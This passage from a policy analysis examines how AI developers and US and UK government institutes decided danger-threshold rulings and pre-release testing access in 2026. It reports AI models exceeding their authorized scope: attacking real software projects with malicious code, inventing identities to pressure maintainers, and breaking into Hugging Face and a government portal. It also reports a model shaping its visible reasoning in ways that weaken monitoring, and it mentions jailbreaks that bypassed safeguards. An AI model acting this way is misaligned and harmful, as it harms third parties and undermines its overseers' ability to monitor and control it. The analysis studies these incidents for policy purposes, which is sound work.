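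Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its current framework is the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April. On its website, it promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when that is. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section thin and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

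ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* summarizes one provision under which Google aims to share information with government authorities if the company itself assesses that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. If a government tester reached the same conclusion first and told Google, this provision would not require Google to do anything.

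None of these provisions lets a government finding determine whether a model has crossed a threshold or stop a release. In a separate document published in May, OpenAI (2026) described how it complies with laws that impose duties on developers, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Choosing the tests and the pass marks

A developer also chooses which tests inform the decision and which scores count as dangerous. The biology chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both choices in unusual detail.

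To decide whether Astra had reached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared the scores with those of human experts. On one test, the pass mark was 80% and Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, reasoning that a model that refuses may well know the answer, and this raised the score to 90%. A tester who used the raw score would have concluded that Astra failed this test.

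Astra passed three of the four marks with refusals counted this way, and would have passed two without the adjustment. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The company chose the more cautious method here, but no outsider required it to.

The threshold for Critical was harder to set. OpenAI was retiring two older tests and introducing three new ones, and it admitted that choosing a pass mark for each new test was difficult. It relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the pass mark on every test in the new set. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how small changes to a human protein would affect its function, and the pass mark was 0.60.

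A flaw in one of the retired tests shows why outside reviewers need more than the scores. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions inferred that only one would, because a label in the software environment contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, and an outside reviewer who saw only the scores could not have found it.

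Besides answering a survey, outsiders contributed to the testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several versions of Astra with OpenAI's filters off and recorded the highest scores it had ever seen on two virology tests. It also supplied the questions for one of OpenAI's four laboratory tests, and OpenAI based that test's pass mark on virologists' scores that SecureBio had reported. But OpenAI chose how high to set the mark and decided what the results meant.

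### OpenAI's Critical ruling on GPT-6 Astra

The ruling on Astra's cyber capabilities took almost four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that after internal evaluations it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

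Because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even this provisional finding led OpenAI to begin monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. The company estimated that such monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, though it attributed that partly to the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

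On 1 September OpenAI ruled that Astra was Critical, a level it had not assigned to any model before. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

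OpenAI based the ruling on benchmarks and on trials in which Astra received the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, with instructions to break into them. OpenAI's own experts supervised the trials for safety but gave no hints. According to OpenAI, Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realized that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

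*Path to Astra* credits none of this to a government tester, although OpenAI had promised in August to work with governments and safety institutes on the responsible release of such models. The card names only one outside tester of cyber capability, Irregular, the private company whose results appeared in the previous section. Irregular saw Astra successfully attack real software but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both conditions for Critical involve hardened systems, so OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results in favour of a lower ruling, but it relied on its own, more alarming results.

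A developer can thus make a decision that hurts its own business even when no government finding requires it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Ordinary users also faced interruptions. When the monitoring flags an action, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, while software connected directly to the model stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

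The Critical ruling also partly served OpenAI's interests. After the Hugging Face incident, the company would have had trouble defending a low rating, and a reputation for dangerous power can help sell a product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes Altman making this point in April about Anthropic's Mythos, when he called it "clearly incredible marketing" to announce a bomb and then offer customers a shelter. Outside confirmation is therefore useful even when a company rates its own model as dangerous. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mostly accepts the Critical ruling but objects to some of the card's reassurances, such as the claim that Astra cannot hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

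#### Where the UK institute disagreed in substance

According to the card, the UK institute also studied whether Astra follows its instructions and whether people can monitor it. In the tests on following instructions, Astra faced difficult simulated cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise by writing malicious code for them and inventing identities to deceive their developers. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might behave differently outside one.

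The institute also found that Astra had become harder to supervise. Many safeguards depend on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Astra could shape that reasoning on request in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. The institute did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor. It had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent.

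OpenAI also found in its own tests that monitoring had become less reliable. It found Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and said this made it confident enough to release the model despite the weaker monitoring. But in its report of 28 September, published after the release, the institute found Astra worse at this than earlier OpenAI models.

Both comparisons can be right because they used different scenarios. In one of OpenAI's tests, the researchers planted a tempting target next to the assigned one, and Astra never attacked the planted one. But this is the clearest known case of a developer and an institute reaching opposite conclusions on a question that mattered to a release, and OpenAI relied on its own comparison. It is not clear whether the institute had given OpenAI its comparison by 3 September, when the company began the release.

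OpenAI added a monitoring system that checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever a customer's task involves tools. The company attributes this decision to its experience of using Astra internally, although the UK findings could have prompted it.

The Astra card's chapters on alignment, monitoring and dangerous capabilities do not mention the US center. The GPT-5.5 card, which OpenAI published in the spring, had separate sections on the center's biology and cyber tests. The center may still have tested Astra's safeguards, or reported privately on classified work.

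### Anthropic's split ruling on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. It judged that the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the one for novel weapons. Any role the US center, the UK institute or private testers had in that judgement is unconfirmed.

Anthropic's earlier system cards give some idea of the part the institutes might have played. The contents list of one from early 2026, probably for Claude Opus 4.6, includes red-teaming "with the CAISI" among its biology tests. Those tests also included Anthropic's own trials and work by other experts, and Anthropic still judged whether the threshold had been crossed.

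Several of Anthropic's rulings in 2026 relied on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used similar reasoning in July, comparing the model with Claude Fable 5. If a new model is no more capable than one the company has already assessed, the company can reuse much of the earlier assessment, which saves work but can also repeat mistakes in the earlier ruling.

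An outside tester can check such a comparison fairly quickly. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the card, reports that the UK institute did so for cyberattacks and found Opus 5 broadly similar to Mythos 5 but modestly worse. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, which Anthropic released in June in two configurations. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant ones lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. The UK result supports Anthropic's view that Opus 5 was no great advance, but only for cyberattacks, so it does not help with the CB thresholds.

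The June card for those two configurations also shows how much the judgment depends on the definition of CB-2. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached CB-2, a threshold Anthropic itself had defined. A government tester could have agreed with every measurement behind that judgment and still disagreed about whether the result met the definition.

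Ruling that Opus 5.5 had crossed CB-1 probably required little new from Anthropic, which already had biological safeguards for widely available models. A CB-2 ruling would presumably have required more. An independent check is therefore most useful on the finding that the model had not crossed CB-2, because the company had more to gain from that conclusion.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

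On 28 September 2026 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

That is a fault in the model's behaviour, not a new level of capability, so the decision was not an ordinary threshold ruling. But when OpenAI ruled on the first Astra, it explained that its safeguards for Critical models have to cover unauthorized actions by the model itself as well as misuse by people. A model could fail that requirement without being more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI may have used the framework's procedure to reach the decision, or its leaders may simply have decided that the risk was too great.

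Neither institute gets credit in the reported explanation. The UK institute had found the same kind of fault in the first Astra, and published its report on the day the news broke. Its finding may have influenced what OpenAI looked for in the next version. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to look, and had built tests for that kind of behaviour after the Hugging Face incident.

Shelving a version may also set OpenAI back less than it appears to. The critic on LessWrong wrote that the company could largely train GPT-6.1 within a week. If so, it could soon replace a shelved version. By December the UK institute had tested another version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

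### Ten models side by side

Much of the evidence on these decisions comes from system cards, which the developers write themselves. A developer decides which outside findings to include and how much space to give them, and it can revise the card later. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. The card's account of the safeguards summarizes an internal report to the Safety Advisory Group and omits details that might help attackers.

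The table covers ten models or products from October 2024 to December 2026. "Unknown" means the point is unconfirmed, not that no test happened. The last column lists changes to the safeguards, the release or the threshold ruling.

| Model | US center tested before release | UK institute tested before release | Institutes' own publications | What the system card says of them | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
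| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Joint report | Unknown | No change known |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Joint report | Unknown | No change known |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Early access to study it; attacked the released version | Yes, safeguards | Short notices; OpenAI gave the details | Unknown | Repairs after findings from both; no effect on release or ruling known |
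| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unknown | Tested; exact timing unknown | UK | Unknown | Anthropic restricted access; no known link to either institute |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Yes, biology and cyber | Yes, cyber and safeguards | UK; no US report known | Separate sections on both | Safeguards updated after UK finding; release went ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Unknown | Yes, according to a peer in the House of Lords | Unknown | Unknown | Released in two configurations; effect of UK finding unknown |
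| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown; not named in the chapters on capabilities and alignment | Yes, alignment and monitoring | UK, 25 days after release began; no US report known | Reports UK findings and their limits | Release delayed and ruling raised to Critical, on OpenAI's own tests |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not; institutes' effect unknown |
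| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Planned release shelved after internal tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Unknown | Tested by December; timing unknown | UK | Unknown | Unknown |

### How much the institutes' findings matter

A sceptic might say that the institutes matter little because the developer always decides whether a threshold has been crossed. If so, developers would base their decisions on their own tests, release models despite unwelcome findings, and hold models back only for their own reasons.

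No institute is known to have changed a threshold ruling or delayed a release. OpenAI's two most restrictive decisions, on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, came from internal tests.

In spring 2026, the UK institute found Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 similarly capable of cyberattacks. Anthropic kept its model from the general public, while OpenAI released its own with filters and gave fuller access to customers it had vetted. Both choices may have been defensible, because the models and the companies' safeguards differed in other ways, but the institute's findings about capability did not determine either choice.

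Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, and that no developer should decide alone whether such a model is safe to release. OpenAI replied that its own campaigns with outside attackers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. Hashim accepted that this might be true, but objected that the company had arranged the check and reported the result, while the government's testers could not confirm it.

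The opposing view is that the institutes have their influence before the decision about the threshold, through fixes and private warnings. This would explain why a developer might spend weeks helping testers attack its safeguards, as OpenAI did in 2025. If this view is right, we would expect the public version of a model to often differ from the one the institute tested, and developers to keep giving access even though no law requires it. Some models might also be released late without explanation.

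Repairs to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5 fit this view, but they also limit what outsiders can conclude from the threshold rulings. If a company fixes a weakness before its advisory group meets, it can truthfully record that the safeguards are sufficient, and the ruling alone will not show that the institute affected it.

Private warnings are much harder to assess because this view implies that they would not appear in the public record. Because the view is consistent with any public record, this one cannot support it. Support would have to come from other evidence, such as a dated finding followed by a change that the developer had not already planned. OpenAI's 2025 account of the repairs to ChatGPT Agent comes close, but it is not independent evidence.

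The table also contains too few models to rule out occasional influence. An institute reportedly tested seven of the ten before general release, if one counts Mythos Preview and accepts the peer's account of Fable 5. If institutes visibly changed the ruling in one release out of four, and releases were independent of each other, the chance of seeing no such change in seven releases would be 0.75<sup>7</sup>, or about 13%. If they changed half of all rulings, the chance would be below 1%. The table is good evidence against frequent, visible influence on rulings, but weak evidence against rare influence, and no evidence about changes that both sides kept secret.

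Every known decision on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold followed the developer's judgement. In Astra's case, that judgement was harsher than the outside cyber tester's results required. Testers from the US and UK governments have also found weaknesses in safeguards, which the developer then fixed.

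## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

Developers decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but in September 2026 the US government tried to control when British testers could see new American models. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them from the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them, and reportedly dropped the request in October. The companies' response is evidence of whose wishes they put first, and the episode comes close to a natural experiment, because no known law obliged them to comply and both had already worked with both institutes.

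The experiment is hard to interpret, though. Nobody has published the request, so its date and exact terms are unknown. Anthropic also had a special reason to take the request seriously, because in June the same government had forced the company to switch off two of its models.

### The June order against Anthropic

Bloomberg's report on the September request, carried by Business Standard, said the US government had earlier in the year blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models "to any foreign national". This was the June suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, says Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before the order, so the government did not strictly block a release.

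The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed on 12 June. Export controls usually apply to published categories of goods and technology, but the Commerce Department uses an is-informed letter to notify a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains.

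Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision in a 2018 statute that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq considered it novel for the department both to claim authority over an AI model and to treat giving someone access to a model as an export. A court might have disagreed with the department on either point, but Anthropic complied within hours.

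Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that its other Claude models stayed available. The government did not at first disclose what had alarmed it. The senators said it was a narrow jailbreak. Mondaq cites public reports that another American company had warned officials about a way to bypass the safeguards and use the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

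Anthropic and the department then negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

In his letter that day, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could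 therefore sell its models abroad by the end of June, but it had accepted some government role in later releases.

The order also covered British testers, since they are foreign nationals and Lutnick made no general exception for allies. But it came too late to affect who tested these models first. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the UK institute had been among the few organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. The institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, so any interruption was short.

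In July, before the dispute over British testing began, Chatham House criticized limits on foreign access for shutting out allied governments and their safety institutes (*The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). It argued that such limits weaken the evidence on what models can do and leave the United States no better prepared for a global emergency caused by AI, such as a financial crash. It also doubted that restrictions imposed just before a release could slow the development of frontier models.

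#### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a similar but milder intervention in late June, when the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to a small group whose names it had shared with the government.

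Sam Altman complied but objected in public. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The same cyber office made the September request, so by then OpenAI had already followed the office's wishes once without a legal order.

The government's role in choosing customers may have become routine. CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who receive their most powerful models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, and an official insisted that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. Both descriptions may be accurate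 on paper, but a company that has recently had to switch off its best product may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request.

### Mythos 5.1 and the missing British test

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners in Project Glasswing can use. Through this programme, technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure use Anthropic's models to find and repair security flaws. The launch announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, both at home and abroad.

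About a week later the Financial Times reported that the UK institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organizations had. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays that they also saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, mentions concern inside the institute and elsewhere in Whitehall.

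ITPro called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Politico's 2024 report on the institute's lack of early access makes that doubtful for Anthropic's older models, but it may well be true of the major models since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Around the same time, Anthropic gave an older powerful model, Mythos 5, to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, so the restriction on foreign public bodies seems to have applied only to the newest model.

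Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee, apparently the Commons Business and Trade Committee. Its chair, Liam Byrne, had written to him on 7 September to complain that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting about AI and the workforce (Byrne, 2026). Byrne wanted a reply by 15 September and did not ask about Mythos.

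De Zoete pointed out that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a passage Mint quotes, he wrote that the institute could test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". His argument is reasonable for advising ministers on where the technology is heading, because a tester who has seen Astra knows roughly what the best models can do. It is weaker for security, because each developer builds its own safeguards and testing Astra cannot reveal flaws in Anthropic's safeguards.

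### The September request and the British reply

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had made the request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. All the sources were anonymous. Neither company denied the report. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

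The American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partner countries. The official said one reason was that the companies are American, and called the practice "our policy with every new frontier model".

The report came at an awkward time for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, two days after he met Trump in New York. Burnham was visiting the United Nations, where he presented Britain as an "honest broker" between countries and proposed a leading role for the institute in AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

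The British government did not publicly criticize the request. In a statement, it called the UK a world leader in AI security and said the institute was still working closely with the US government and with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Officials played down the effect on the institute. On 9 September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson had given a similar answer to questions about Mythos 5.1, citing the test of Astra the week before.

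In this reply, the government defended the institute's record but did not make clear whether the companies were withholding models. It had good reason to avoid a public quarrel, which might have offended both Washington and the companies the institute depends on.

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could now give the UK institute early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

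Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the news the next day in a speech reported in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He said the government had worked with Washington to "retain" the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. "Retain" implies that Britain had never quite lost access, whereas the press reported that access had been restored. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives to talk.

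*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could see again. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Either the request went to more companies than Politico knew, or the later article listed the main developers the institute works with. If Google DeepMind did receive the request, the US government was asking a London-based company to withhold its models from the British government, to which the company had promised priority access.

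When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

#### What the 17 days measure

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned "after 17 days", a figure commentators have often repeated. It is the number of days from Politico's report on 24 September to the Telegraph's on 11 October. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and may have changed its mind some days before the Telegraph found out.

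The actual interruption could have been much longer. It lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and more if the institute would normally have received the model weeks before launch. It could also have been shorter than 17 days in practice if neither company had a model ready for British testing in that period.

The dates also cast doubt on the common account that Anthropic excluded the institute from testing Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* gives this account, as does Butcher, who dates what he calls an order to September. But Anthropic released the model on 1 September and had to decide who would test it before then, so a request made later that month cannot have caused the exclusion. The request may have been older than Butcher thought, or Anthropic may have acted on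 the understanding it reached with Lutnick in June.

### Was it policy for every new frontier model?

If the American official was right, the US government should have reviewed each new frontier model before the UK institute received it, but this can only be partly checked from public records.

| Model | Release | UK institute tested it before release | Does this fit the official's claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
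| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Yes, according to a minister | Poorly; Lutnick's approval came after release |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited release on 26 June | Unknown | Partly; the US government saw its capabilities first, but the order relative to Britain is unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organizations only | No | Yes, though the exclusion lasted beyond the launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | Yes | Only if American officials reviewed it first, which is unconfirmed |
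| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unconfirmed | Cannot tell |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | Unconfirmed | Cannot tell |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Date unconfirmed; tested by December | Unknown | No test of the claim, because Washington had dropped the request |

The official's claim is hardest to reconcile with Fable 5. The institute had the model before release, and the US government intervened three days after it. Lutnick said the department analyzed and approved the model in the two weeks after the order, which suggests that the government had not already completed its review, though American officials may have looked at the model earlier and missed the jailbreak. The claim is therefore more believable as a description of policy since late June than of policy throughout the year.

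The official said only that the United States would go first, so the UK institute's access to Astra before release does not refute the claim. OpenAI had disclosed in early August that Astra might be Critical, which left almost four weeks for an American review before the release began. The UK institute's limited time with the model could mean that it had to wait for the Americans, but it could also be the result of ordinary commercial haste. Both institutes also had short access in 2024, when nobody is known to have asked for one country to go first.

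The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December, which supports Narayan's confidence that cooperation would continue. Whether it had the model before release is unconfirmed.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connected Politico's report with the launch of the two models on 22 September and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had kept from the institute in a month. Neither company had confirmed this when he wrote. Anyone could use Opus 5.5 by then, so withholding the public version from British officials would have achieved nothing. A request about it would have mattered only before the launch, or for a version without safeguards. The institute may also have chosen not to test either model, since de Zoete said it aimed to cover large advances across the industry, not every release.

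No one has confirmed that the institute has since received Mythos 5.1. Narayan's promise about the latest generation of models suggests that it would, but the joint work the institute and Anthropic published after the reversal was on the older Mythos 5.

### Explanations for the hold

The official explanation was security. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software endangers every organization that uses it. If American agencies get the model first, they can look for the flaws in their own systems and fix them before more people are able to exploit them. The risk was real. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

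This explains an early American test better than it explains keeping the model from the UK institute. A few dozen British government testers add little danger when private companies already have the model. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told the Guardian in October that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, the developers' own computers were a bigger weakness than the British testers. Delay also weakens American security, because the UK institute finds flaws in safeguards, which developers then fix.

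British officials suspected protectionism, by which they probably meant that American companies and their government were starting to keep the best technology at home. The word usually means protecting domestic firms from foreign competitors, but the UK institute sells nothing that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic. Restricting Mythos 5.1 to US organizations fits the officials' looser sense, as does the remark that "they're American companies". But OpenAI gave the institute Astra within days of Anthropic's exclusion, and the administration relented within weeks. A firm policy of keeping the technology at home would probably have lasted longer.

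A third possibility is that Anthropic was being cautious on its own initiative. It had kept the first Mythos model from the public in April, before any export order. It also had a recent reason to worry about outside tests. In one of the UK institute's cyber evaluations in July, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After failing at first, it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

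The attack did not succeed. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic later replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Such an incident might make a company hesitate to supply a newer model with relaxed safeguards for the same sort of test. But Anthropic has not given this as its reason, and comparable American organizations reportedly received Mythos 5.1, though general caution about outside testing would have applied to them too.

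### Three readings of who decided

#### The developer's home state decides

On this reading, Britain sees American models when Washington allows it. The June order is the strongest evidence, since the Commerce Department used legal force and Anthropic obeyed within hours. The more modest request about GPT-5.6 also worked. In September Anthropic said publicly that it was coordinating with the US government on foreign access, which it would hardly need to do if the choice were entirely its own. British access returned because American officials changed their minds after Narayan had lobbied. Narayan's remark about relying on someone else's technology is close to an admission that Washington made the key decision.

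Astra, however, is evidence that the US government did not have secure control over testing, unless American officials had cleared it first. The September request also had no known legal force, and the White House dropped it without any public concession from Britain. A government with secure control would not obviously have needed to make the request, or had a reason to drop it so soon.

Even if the home state does decide, the US center gains little. The request came from the White House's cyber office and the June order from the Commerce Secretary, and neither rested on any known finding by the center. The UK institute had not tested Mythos 5.1, so it had no finding for an American one to override. Because the dispute was about who got access and in what order, it doesn't show whose results a developer would trust if both institutes had tested the same model.

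#### The United States claimed only first access

The wording of the request suggests a narrower reading, that Washington wanted access first and did not object to Britain having it afterwards. An executive order of 2 June had already provided for something similar. According to RUSI, it allows for a voluntary preview of models above a classified threshold, which the US government would receive before any other trusted partner. If this reading is right, the UK test of Astra was consistent with the request, and British officials had some reason to play down the matter.

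Mythos 5.1 is a problem for this view. American organizations were using the model from 1 September, so a first look should have been over by then. On 24 September, Politico still described Anthropic as withholding it. American agencies may have needed the extra weeks to repair their systems. But NDTV Profit described the policy as requiring White House approval before the companies shared a model, which would give the government power over each transfer, not just earlier access.

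The difference can disappear in practice. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer from the first section, finishes a model on 1 February and plans to release it on 1 March. If the American review takes three weeks, the UK institute has one week left to test. If it takes four, the institute has no time before release, even though nobody has refused it access. First access is a modest request only if the review has a deadline or the developer is willing to postpone the launch, and neither condition is known to have been part of the September request.

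#### Developers choose whom to please

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test, and two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra after a British test. The difference suggests that each company judged for itself how much American displeasure it could risk, since the result might have been the same for both if Washington had been deciding.

Anthropic had more to fear after its clashes with the Pentagon in March and the Commerce Department in June. The UK institute has no power to punish a developer, so leaving it out may have looked like a low-risk way to avoid a third clash. Giving ENISA an older model would have pleased the European Union without sending the newest one abroad. Anthropic kept up its relationship with the UK institute, and on 23 October the two published their findings on the GitHub attack.

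However, the companies were not releasing comparable products. Anthropic meant Mythos 5.1 for a closed group and had relaxed its safeguards, while OpenAI was preparing Astra for the public with its filters on. American officials may have been stricter about the first kind of model, in which case the companies' different behaviour would reflect different instructions. Anthropic's decision also came so soon after the June order that it is hard to call it a free choice. The evidence best fits a mixture of the home-state and developer-choice readings, in which Washington could attach serious consequences to refusal and each developer then assessed what those consequences would be for itself. Separating the two readings would require a case in which both companies received the same request about similar models, and the public record does not contain one.

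## Laws, orders and proposals that would give a finding legal force

The US government's September request had no known legal force, and neither institute can order a developer to do anything. Legislators could change that by requiring developers to submit models for testing, or by attaching consequences to the findings. Officials in Washington, London, Brussels and several American states have written rules or promises involving testing. These differ in who does the testing, whether developers must cooperate and what happens after a bad result. No American or British rule or promise is known to give formal weight to a foreign government's finding.

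### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. For frontier models, the order provides only for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a testing process. They were to develop classified benchmarks and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides whether a model meets that threshold. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and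 can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order does not mention the US center. The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they designed the process. But the NSA director does not have to consult anyone from NIST before ruling on a model. The only formal ruling under the order comes from an intelligence agency, and the public can't see the standard behind it.

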